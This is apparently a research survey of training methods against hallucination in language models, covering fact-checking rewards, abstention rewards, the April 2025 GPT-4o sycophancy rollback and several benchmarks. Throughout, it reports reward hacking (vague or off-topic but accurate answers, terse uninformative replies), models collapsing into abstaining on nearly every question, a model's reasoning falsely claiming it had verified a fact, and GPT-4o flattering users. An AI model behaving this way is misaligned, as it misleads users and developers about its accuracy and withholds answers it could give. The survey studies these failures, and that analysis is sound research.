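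On held-out prompts, GPT-4o-mini flagged hallucinations in 42.4% of answers from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Ordinary DPO reduced this to 30.2%, and the new method to 8.4%. Swapping labels alone gave 28.0%, little better than ordinary DPO, while adding the extra weight alone gave 15.0%. Wrong preferences were apparently a smaller problem in this dataset than the weak emphasis on accuracy. Ordinary DPO increased the hallucination rate in five of the seven models tested, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters. The new method reduced the rate in six and raised it in the seventh, Gemma-2 2B, from 9.8% to 11.6%.

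These numbers warrant some caution because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the test. Its scores correlated fairly well with human scores on a sample (0.8), but they sometimes reflected good behaviour rather than accuracy. In one example, a model complied with a request for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption, and GPT-4o-mini gave the answer 1 out of 10 for factuality because it promoted illegal acts. It gave a refusal of the same request 9. Part of the reported fall in hallucination may therefore be due to a rise in refusals.

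The effect was much smaller on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions. Hallucination rates there were already low, and the new method reduced them in four models and increased them in three, never by more than 2 points. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%, although it had improved most on the held-out prompts. The result on multiple-choice TruthfulQA is more convincing because the test needs no AI judge. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.5% with the new method and fell to 47.2% with ordinary DPO.

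Chaduvula and colleagues also varied the number of automatically labeled pairs used to train this model. Training on a quarter of the pairs gave a hallucination rate of 5.0%, while half the pairs and the full set both gave 1.2%.

### When a model is sure and wrong

Labels from self-consistency are attractive because they require neither people nor reference texts. They work as long as a model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, but they can't correct errors the model makes with high confidence.

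If a model says in 18 of 20 answers that Yo-Yo Ma took up the cello at ten, that claim scores 0.9. A biography with the correct age, four, also gets 0.9 for its claim, because the program turns both claims into the same question and scores them only by the size of the largest group of matching answers, without checking whether that group agrees with the claim. Two biographies that differ only in this age would tie, and the program would drop the pair.

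The method can also penalize a true claim. Suppose the model gives different years for when Ma founded the Silk Road Project, and its most common answer, the correct 1998, appears in only 8 of 20 replies. That claim scores 0.4, so a biography with the true date ranks below an otherwise equal one with the false age.

Training on such labels can still reduce the total number of errors. Suppose a well-calibrated model writes a biography with ten claims at 90% confidence and ten at 50%. About six of the 20 claims will be false. If training replaces the 50% claims with 90% ones, about two will be false. But the model will tend to repeat those errors, so asking it again is unlikely to expose them.

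The medical results suggest this problem but don't prove it. For Llama-1 7B, self-consistency raised the share of correct claims only from 63.0% to 64.2%, and the number of false claims per answer rose slightly. Wikipedia checks raised the share to 70.7%. The model may be confidently wrong more often about medicine than about famous people, but medical claims may also be harder to turn into clear questions.

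In *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) used a program to rank a model's answers. It measures how similar the answers are to one another, checks the model's internal activity for signs of knowledge, and compares the answers with a reference answer that GPT-3.5 has taken from Wikipedia. If the model seems to have learned the fact, a correct answer ranks above an admission of uncertainty. If not, the admission ranks above a wrong answer. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, then used it to guide PPO training.

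The program's labels matched a human annotator's on 81% of 200 answers. After training, TruthfulQA scores rose for four of the five models tested, from 43.7% to 49.1% in the best case, and fell slightly for the fifth. The scheme sorts answers into four states, according to whether the model has the relevant knowledge and whether the answer honestly reflects that. None of the four covers an answer that accurately reflects something false the model has learned. The reference answer gives some protection against such errors, but only by reintroducing an outside source.

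To find confident errors, people would have to audit claims on which the model is consistent, which most selective schemes skip. Checking 200 of these claims would cost about $1,500 at Niwa and colleagues' price per claim. If a tenth were false, the audit would estimate that rate with a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

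## Reinforcement learning with a fact-checking reward

A fixed set of fact-checked pairs goes out of date as training proceeds. The pairs contain errors that the original model made, and a partly trained model may make different ones. Online reinforcement learning instead checks new answers throughout training. For each prompt, the model generates a group of answers, a program scores them for accuracy, and the update makes higher-scoring answers more likely.

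Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer with the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and the advantage $A_i$ sets the direction and strength of the update. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

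Unlike a checker used to rank offline pairs, one used during training has to be fast, because training can't continue without its scores. It also has to be hard to exploit. The policy keeps producing new answers, and training reinforces any that score well because of a flaw in the checker. In a fixed dataset, such a flaw can only misrank existing answers.

Chen and colleagues, a team at Meta, trained on about 3,900 prompts with four answers to each, about 15,700 answers in total. The original VeriScore code takes two minutes per answer, so checking them one after another would have taken about 22 days. Their faster version extracts and verifies an answer's claims in parallel and takes under five seconds per answer, which cuts the total to less than a day. It still needed 32 high-end GPUs, while the training itself used 40. Human checks at $4 per answer would have cost about $63,000, and training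 would have had to pause at every step until they were done.

### Reasoning models that hallucinate more

The Meta project began with the problem of hallucination in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning mainly on mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check the result. On six tests of long factual answers, DeepSeek-R1's hallucination rate was 10 percentage points higher than that of DeepSeek-V3, a comparable model without reasoning training, and QwQ-32B's was 13 points higher than Qwen-2.5-32B's.

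QwQ gave more correct facts per answer than its counterpart (27.3, compared with 21.9), but DeepSeek-R1 gave fewer (27.0, compared with 30.7). The GPT-4o judge still preferred the reasoning models' answers 68% and 55% of the time, so a developer relying on it would have missed the loss of accuracy. Chen and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code neglects factual accuracy. They didn't test this directly, and all four models are now old.

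### A reward with three parts

To train a reasoning model for factual accuracy, Chen and colleagues used this reward:

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}\big[\text{judged better than the reference answer}\big]$$

$F$ is the number of correct claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format scores −1 regardless of its content.

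The table applies the formula to three invented answers. The totals leave out the relevance bonus, which adds 0.1 to any answer that beats the reference.

| Correct claims | Plain precision | $F/(T+1)$ | $\log(1+F)$ | Total, $\lambda=0$ | Total, $\lambda=0.01$ | Total, $\lambda=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 2.30 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 1.05 |
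| 40 of 50 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 3.71 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 1.16 |

Plain precision ranks the one-fact answer highest, but adding 1 to the denominator puts that answer last. Chen and colleagues added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero, but it also makes very short answers unprofitable. Padding an answer with guesses doesn't pay either. An extra claim that has probability $p$ of being right raises the smoothed precision, on average, only if

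$$p>\frac{F}{T+1}$$

For the answer with 9 of 10 correct claims, the model would have to be 82% sure of the next one.

The logarithmic term discourages vague answers by rewarding each correct fact, with a smaller reward for each additional one. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.1 lowers the confidence needed to add another claim from 82% to 73%. The answer with 40 correct claims then scores higher than the one with 9, as it does for any $\lambda$ above about 0.024. By choosing $\lambda$, a developer therefore decides how much inaccuracy to accept in exchange for detail. Chen and colleagues turned this term off in their main model ($\lambda=0$, $\mu=0.1$) and tried $\lambda$ values of 0.01 and 0.1 in separate experiments.

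Neither of these terms measures whether a response answers the question. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but contained almost nothing about Wildes. The relevance term is meant to withhold the bonus from such an answer. With $\mu$ at 0.1, the bonus is small, but it can determine which of two answers with similar scores ranks higher. In the table, with $\lambda=0$, the answer with 40 correct claims would score higher than the one with 9 (0.88 to 0.82) if only the longer answer earned the bonus.

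### What each part contributed

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with different versions of the reward. These are averages over the six tests, with GPT-4o comparing each model's answers with the original model's:

| Reward | Precision | Correct claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
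| Precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (main model) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Compared with the original model, the main model had a hallucination rate 23.1 percentage points lower and gave 23% more correct facts, with no loss of helpfulness. It was still unreliable on hard subjects such as biographies. Its precision there rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, which means the checker found no support for more than half of its claims.

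The version trained on precision and detail had the best precision in the table, but its answers were the least helpful. It had learned to add general statements that were true but less relevant, a milder form of the problem in the Leon Wildes answer. Precision and the number of correct facts can both improve while the answers get worse. A developer who tracked only those two figures would have picked this version.

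DPO on 3,700 fact-checked pairs reached nearly the same precision as the main model (67.8%), but its answers won only 37.8% of comparisons. The DPO pairs took no account of relevance, so the difference can't be attributed to online training alone. The online version trained only on precision is a closer match to DPO, and it won 43.5%. About 6 points of the nearly 17-point gap in win rate between DPO and the main model therefore came with online training, and about 11 came with the relevance term.

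Chen and colleagues did not have people check these results, citing the cost. They acknowledge that the model may have adapted to VeriScore's quirks. As a partial safeguard, they used different models for the final tests than for training, but both stages extract claims and search for evidence in the same way.

The reward also checks only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine among the hospital's psychiatrists, and the trained model did not repeat this error. But the trained model's reasoning included the claim that it had previously verified the hospital's address, although it had no search tool to do so.

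### Searching before training instead of during it

Even a fast checker depends on outside search services. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu (2025) moved all the searching to a preparatory stage. They had the original model write eight answers to each prompt, extracted the claims and checked them against a copy of Wikipedia. After removing duplicates and minor points, they kept the supported claims as a checklist. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the checklist had about 11 facts per prompt.

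They also used the supported and refuted claims to train a truthfulness reward model, which gives any claim a score between 0 and 1 without looking anything up. The factual part of the reward for an answer is then

$$\frac14\cdot\frac{n_c}{n_c+n_x+n_m}+\frac14\cdot\frac{n_c}{n_c+n_x}+\frac12\,\bar s$$

where $n_c$ is the number of checklist facts that the answer states correctly, $n_x$ the number it contradicts and $n_m$ the number it omits. The average truthfulness score of all its claims is $\bar s$. An answer that covers 7 of 11 facts, contradicts 1 and has an average score of 0.8 earns 0.78. Smaller terms cover length, format and general quality.

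The checklist partly solves the problem of measuring recall, because it lists facts that the model has already shown it can state. With Qwen2.5-14B, training on both the checklist and the truthfulness score raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 46.8% to 61.2%. Training on the truthfulness score alone raised it to 69.6% but made the model overcautious. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, this model's score on a measure of how close each answer came to 32 correct facts fell from 0.66 to 0.37. Training on the checklist alone kept that measure at 0.68 but raised the share of supported claims in biographies only to 48.8%.

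A simpler reward achieves much of this balance. Li, Wang and colleagues started from a fine-tuned model and trained it with a reward that combined a live FActScore check with a bonus for the number of claims. Its combined score for precision and recall was almost the same as that of their own method on two of three tests. On the third, it scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for their method.

The clearer advantage is speed. Scoring the answers took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for live FActScore checks. Preparation took about 20 hours, but the faster scoring would make up for that time after roughly 80 steps.

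The truthfulness reward model is a weak point. The 14B version was 83% accurate on a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, but only about 5% of the claims available for its training were false. With that share of false claims, and the same error rate on true and false ones, about four in five of the claims it marks as false would be true. Li, Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that relying on the original model's knowledge could reinforce its mistakes. The Wikipedia checks correct some of these, but the method is designed not to teach the model new facts.

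### One error, no reward

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) blame partial credit for much of the reward hacking. Their binary reward is 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. The checker reads the whole answer at once, which is two to four times as fast as checking claims separately.

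The table compares rewards for training Qwen3-8B. The long-answer and short-answer figures are each averages of two tests, and the last column is a win rate on general instructions.

| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | General win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| DPO on fact-checked pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| Online, AI judge of quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
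| Online, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Online, binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

The AI judge made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. The VeriScore reward improved accuracy but led to vaguer answers. It appears to have lacked the relevance term that the Meta team used, so the comparison doesn't show that a binary reward beats the full three-part reward.

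In biographies, the binary reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). The reward favours shorter answers because they contain fewer claims that could be wrong. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being right, an answer with 30 claims has a 4% chance of being free of errors, and one with 10 claims has a 35% chance. At 4% per answer, about seven in ten groups of eight answers would contain no error-free answer, and the model would learn nothing from those groups.

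For short questions, "I don't know" contradicts nothing and earns the same reward as a correct answer, so the reward alone gives the model no reason to answer. The KL penalty keeps it answering by holding it close to the starting model, which nearly always attempted an answer. On PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects, the trained model abstained 55.2% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and correct ones from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers told the model to guess, its accuracy was as high as before training, so it hadn't forgotten the facts.

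The KL penalty has to be strong enough for this to work. In one experiment with $\beta$ at 0.001, the model exploited the reward by writing very short, uninformative answers. Raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this. The right strength probably varies between models, since the main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001.

### Paying for "I don't know"

Another approach gives abstention its own value, between those of correct and wrong answers. The idea predates today's assistants, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) credits a 2019 proposal by Godin and colleagues. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, give +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If $a$ is the reward for abstaining, a model with confidence $c$ gains from answering only when

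$$c-(1-c)>a,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c>\frac{1+a}{2}$$

Wei and colleagues tried several values of $a$ with Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions supplied with retrieved documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | none | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
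| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Treating abstention like an error gave the most correct answers but almost eliminated abstention, as expected when guessing scores no worse than abstaining. Raising the reward for abstention from −0.5 to 0 was a good tradeoff, since it reduced errors by 7.5 points and correct answers by only 1.1 points. Raising it further to +0.5 reduced errors by only another 3.6 points and correct answers by 6.1 points.

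The three-valued reward leads to more refusals when the model has no documents. In that setting, it cut wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%, averaged over four question sets, but the model abstained on nearly half the questions. Correct answers fell by only about one percentage point. Larger models gained less because they had fewer errors to remove. With documents, a 32-billion-parameter model went from 27.1% wrong answers on CRAG to 18.2%.

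Training on fresh answers also reduced errors. DPO on fixed pairs left 51.1% of answers wrong across the four sets with documents, compared with 18.8% for online training. Three rounds of DPO with new pairs each time lowered the rate to 31.7%, but a fourth raised it to 42.8%.

A developer can also let the user choose how cautious the model should be. *TIAR* (2026) describes a scheme in which the user sets a risk score $t$ between 0 and 1, and abstention receives a reward of $2t-1$. By the formula above, the break-even confidence then equals $t$, so a user who sets $t$ to 0.9 is asking for answers only when the model is at least 90% sure.

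### When the model stops answering

That arithmetic assumes training maximises the average reward, but GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, abstaining gets a positive advantage whenever it earns more than a wrong answer, and the size of the difference has no effect. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that early in training such groups outnumber the other groups that teach the model about abstention. The policy can then move quickly towards abstaining on everything. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, the rewards are equal and learning stops.

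Their remedy bases the reward on whether the model seems able to answer. If any answer in the group is correct, correct answers earn +1, while errors and abstentions both earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn +1 and errors earn −1. An initial stage uses part of the training data and rewards only correct answers, so that the model improves its answers before it learns when to abstain. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, without retrieved documents, on Natural Questions, which has short factual answers.

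| Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Correct answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Fixed +1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

KARL raised the share of correct answers by 7.8 points over the fixed reward, and the share of wrong answers by 5.2 points. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Its rule may cause some of the extra errors, because it treats abstaining as a mistake when at least one answer in a group of eight is correct. A model with a 10% chance of being right will produce at least one correct answer in such a group 57% of the time.

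With Qwen2.5-7B, the fixed reward led the model to abstain on 83.0% of the same questions and cut the share of correct answers from 23.0% to 11.9%. Wei and colleagues trained that model on different questions, and it still answered 23.5% of this set correctly, so the severity of the problem depends on the details of training, including the checker. When they replaced their language-model checker with a simple rule, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got essentially none right. A rule that marks correct answers as wrong because of their phrasing would produce that result, since abstaining becomes the only safe choice.

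Other 2026 methods adjust the reward during training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that use a search engine. Its basic reward for refusing to answer a question is 1 minus the model's estimated ability to answer it. The method lowers this reward when the model refuses too often across a batch of questions and raises it when the model refuses too rarely.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) argues that the collapse follows from the mathematics of treating abstention as one more possible reply. Its proposed repair is close to a method by Damani and colleagues, in which the model reports its confidence $q$ alongside its answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus a Brier penalty, the squared gap between $q$ and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not). If the penalty has weight $w$ and the model honestly reports its true chance $c$, the expected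 reward is

$$c-w\,c(1-c)$$

With $w$ at 2 and $c$ at 0.3, this is −0.12. The model could earn 0 instead by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence. Keeping $w$ below 1 removes that incentive, which is why the paper requires correctness to carry more weight than calibration. The developer can then hide answers below a chosen confidence without training the model to refuse.

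### What people still decide

None of these methods needs a person to compare answers during training, but people's choices, such as where the prompts come from, still shape the result. Chen and colleagues at Meta tried having a language model pick fact-seeking questions from real conversations, but many were poor. They instead had a model write 7,000 new prompts, guided by examples from two existing collections. The three-valued rewards also need an answer key for each question, and Li, Wang and colleagues' general-quality term uses a Skywork reward model built with human-checked labels.

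People also choose the sources and the weights. A fact check can't determine whether an answer with 40 correct claims and 10 errors is better than one with 9 correct claims and 1 error, or how many extra refusals are acceptable to avoid one error. The Meta team considered two of its settings reasonable, depending on whether a developer prefers accuracy or detail.

Human checks seem most valuable in final audits, where these experiments used them least. The Meta model's answers average about 40 claims. Auditing 200 answers would cost about $800 to $1,200 at the 10 to 15 cents per claim that biography checks cost in 2023, or about $60,000 at the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid. Even the cheaper audit could reveal whether the reward no longer matched factual accuracy, as long as the auditors also recorded irrelevant and missing information.

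### Claims that no source settles

Checkers often find too little evidence to judge a claim. In Li, Wang and colleagues' data for the 14B model, this happened with 17% of claims, more than four times the share that Wikipedia refuted. The figure was 32% even for prompts built from Wikipedia articles.

Each reward handles these claims differently. Suppose a biography says that Yo-Yo Ma disliked his first cello, and no available page mentions it. A VeriScore reward counts the claim as unsupported, which teaches the model to leave out such details even when they are true. The binary reward penalizes only contradicted claims, so this one goes unpenalized even if the model invented it. Li, Wang and colleagues leave undecided claims out of both the checklist and the training data for their truthfulness model. The truthfulness model must still score similar claims later, using what it learned from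 better-documented ones.

Chen, Asai and colleagues also discarded every training prompt for which they found fewer than three web pages. This makes the reward more reliable, but the model gets no direct training on the subjects that are hardest to fact-check. Its behaviour on those subjects depends on how well its training on other subjects generalises, and Yuan and colleagues' tests with biographies showed that it may generalise poorly. A developer could reward abstention on all such prompts, but this would suppress true answers. To reward the true answers, someone who knows the subject would have to write the reference that the search did not find.

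## What deployed systems show

Companies that offer assistants to the public train them with a combination of human labels, AI labels and automatic checks, and seldom change only one at a time. Their products show how the methods work at full scale, but rarely which method caused a result. The clearest exception is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. It added a new kind of human feedback to the reward.

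### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out the new version over a Thursday and Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model had become sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. The company's example answers for supervised fine-tuning come from people or existing models. Its reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

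OpenAI's April update to ChatGPT changed how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased it further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and did not publish the signals' weights.

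An example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Let the total reward be

$$r=(1-w)\,r_{\text{primary}}+w\,r_{\text{clicks}}$$

and suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above an agreeable one, while the clicks score the agreeable answer 1.5 points higher. The frank answer then has the higher total as long as $w$ is below 0.4. Say that $w$ starts at 0.30 and that each of three changes has the effect of raising it by 0.05. With any one of them, the frank answer leads by 0.125 points, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the best policy multiplies its odds by about 3.5. With all three, the agreeable answer leads by the same margin and gains the same factor. A developer who tests the changes one at a time would approve each of them.

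OpenAI also tested the combined update before release. Automated tests found no problems, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update based on the users' positive response. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy specifically.

That verdict came from an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The new reward had trained the model to get thumbs-up clicks, so a test that counted those clicks was poorly suited to revealing the problem. Experiments that use the same fact checker to label the training pairs and score the results have the same weakness.

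### Flattery and factual error

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. Sycophancy can produce factual errors, but it doesn't have to. If a user says that Yo-Yo Ma took up the cello at ten and the model agrees, the answer is both sycophantic and false. If the user shares a dull essay about Ma and the model calls it brilliant, the praise contains no claim that a fact checker could test, so FActScore would not count it as an error.

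Most of the behaviour that OpenAI described is of the second kind. Encouraging someone's anger, for example, is bad advice but not a factual error. Neither of the company's accounts gives a factual error rate for the model before or after the update, so the episode doesn't show that ChatGPT became less accurate.

OpenAI added human feedback to its training by giving users more say in the reward, and by its own judgement the model got worse, because the new feedback weakened a better signal. There is also reason to doubt that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would improve factual accuracy. People mostly ask about things they don't know and take only a second to click, so they are probably even less likely to spot a factual error than a paid labeller who looks nothing up. Users do notice some errors, such as when a program fails to run. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something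 went wrong, but a thumbs-up on a biography is much weaker evidence that the dates in it are right.

At the time, OpenAI tested for hallucination mainly to track overall progress, and the results had little influence on launches. After the withdrawal, it committed to treating hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models before release. In the earlier account, the company said it would revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction. That should help with bad advice, whose results users eventually see, more than with a false birth date, which most users never discover.

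### HalluHard and answers that need citations

Error rates for released models depend heavily on the questions. OpenAI reports an error rate of around 1% without web search for its GPT-5 family on LongFact, a test of long answers about mostly well-documented topics. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure as a sign that older tests have become too easy. On the paper's own test, GPT-5 with reasoning but no web search had a hallucination rate of 64.8%.

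The test has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question is whether a court would admit testimony that the defendant had talked the night before the alleged crime about visiting his mother 1,000 miles away. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Each conversation has three turns, with a language model playing the user and writing a follow-up question after each answer. The model under test must cite sources for its factual claims.

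To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of the first three fields and sampled up to five claims from every answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per field. An automatic judge based on GPT-5-mini looks for each cited source and reads its text, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist as described or doesn't support the claim. In one example, a model cited a real paper on SimpleQA but said that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the answers must not change over time.

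For programming, the judge marks a whole answer as hallucinated if it uses a package, function or argument that doesn't exist. The table gives hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
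| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Web search cut the average rate by 16 points for GPT-5.2 and by 30 points for Opus 4.5, but GPT-5.2's rate rose by 2 points on legal questions and Opus 4.5's rose by 3 points on programming. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance. The standard error is at least 1.7 points for the legal difference, with 1,500 claims on each side, and about 2.6 points for the programming difference, with 600 answers.

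This definition counts a true claim attributed to the wrong paper as a hallucination, so a rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the claims were false. Without web search, a model has to recall its references from memory. On research questions, 38.6% of Opus 4.5's claims had a faulty reference without search, compared with 7.0% with it. The share of claims that the cited source didn't support was higher, but fell from 83.9% without search to 29.5% with it. For GPT-5.2, that share fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

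Fan and colleagues think the choice of sources explains part of the gap between the two models. GPT-5.2 more often found research papers, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open, while Claude relied more on encyclopaedias. A model can therefore do better on this test by citing pages that are easier to read, even if it doesn't know more.

The automatic judge is fairly reliable, but the evidence for that is thin. Two postgraduate students checked whether the source supported each of just over 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. This took around ten hours because they had to understand the papers first. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of verdicts, and the judge matched their consensus on 87.9%. Nobody ran the same comparison for legal or medical claims.

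Sampling five claims per answer makes the scoring practical, and Fan and colleagues argue that it also allows a fair comparison between models that write different amounts. The comparison is only partly fair, because the sample still measures factual precision, which favours a model that makes only a few safe claims.

The test also shows how errors spread through a conversation. In the three fields with citations, error rates tended to rise in later turns, and 3 to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later. In programming, error rates fell, perhaps because the follow-up questions were narrower. Most preference pairs in the experiments described earlier compare single answers, so labellers can't see whether the model will later build on a mistake.

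In a separate test with 350 short questions, the models abstained more often when asked about invented artworks and papers than about real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains just enough about an obscure subject to make a guess worthwhile.

### How often a model guesses when it doesn't know

AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, measures knowledge and willingness to abstain together. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 short questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. The models have no search tool, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. A grading model then marks each reply as correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) or not attempted ($a$). With those letters standing for the number of replies of each kind, the two main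 measures are

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a},\qquad\text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the percentage of questions the model answers wrongly out of those it does not answer correctly, rather than out of all questions. When the test came out in November 2025, GPT-5 at its high setting answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all questions.

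The net score subtracts a point for each error, so a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, as calculated in the theory section. A model that abstained from every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 models at launch. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8.

Scores have risen a lot since then. On a later page for the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the top results on the new set. The table combines those results for two models, and the figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones using the formulas above.

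| Model and setting | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of all the models tested, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score. Fable gives about 9 more correct answers per 100 questions than Gemini, and about 17 more wrong ones. Fable would score higher than Gemini if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half the credit for a correct one. The test's designers chose to make the two equal in the net score.

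Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. But its net score is not among the top three, so by the same formulas it answered at most about half of the questions correctly. It makes few errors partly because it leaves many questions without a full answer.

A model with a low hallucination rate can also give users many wrong answers. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26%, but it answered just 16% of the questions correctly, so it was wrong on about 22% of them. Fable 5.1 was wrong on the same share, although its hallucination rate is more than twice as high. The two models answered different versions of the test, so these figures can't show which is better, but they do show how much the hallucination rate depends on what a model knows.

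Comparisons over time also need care, because Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in August that better grading had slightly raised scores on several of its tests, and AA-Omniscience was among the tests it updated. Memorised questions seem to be a smaller problem. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private, and across 86 models the net scores on the two parts were almost perfectly correlated (0.991), with an average difference of 0.2 points.

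### What developers disclose about feedback

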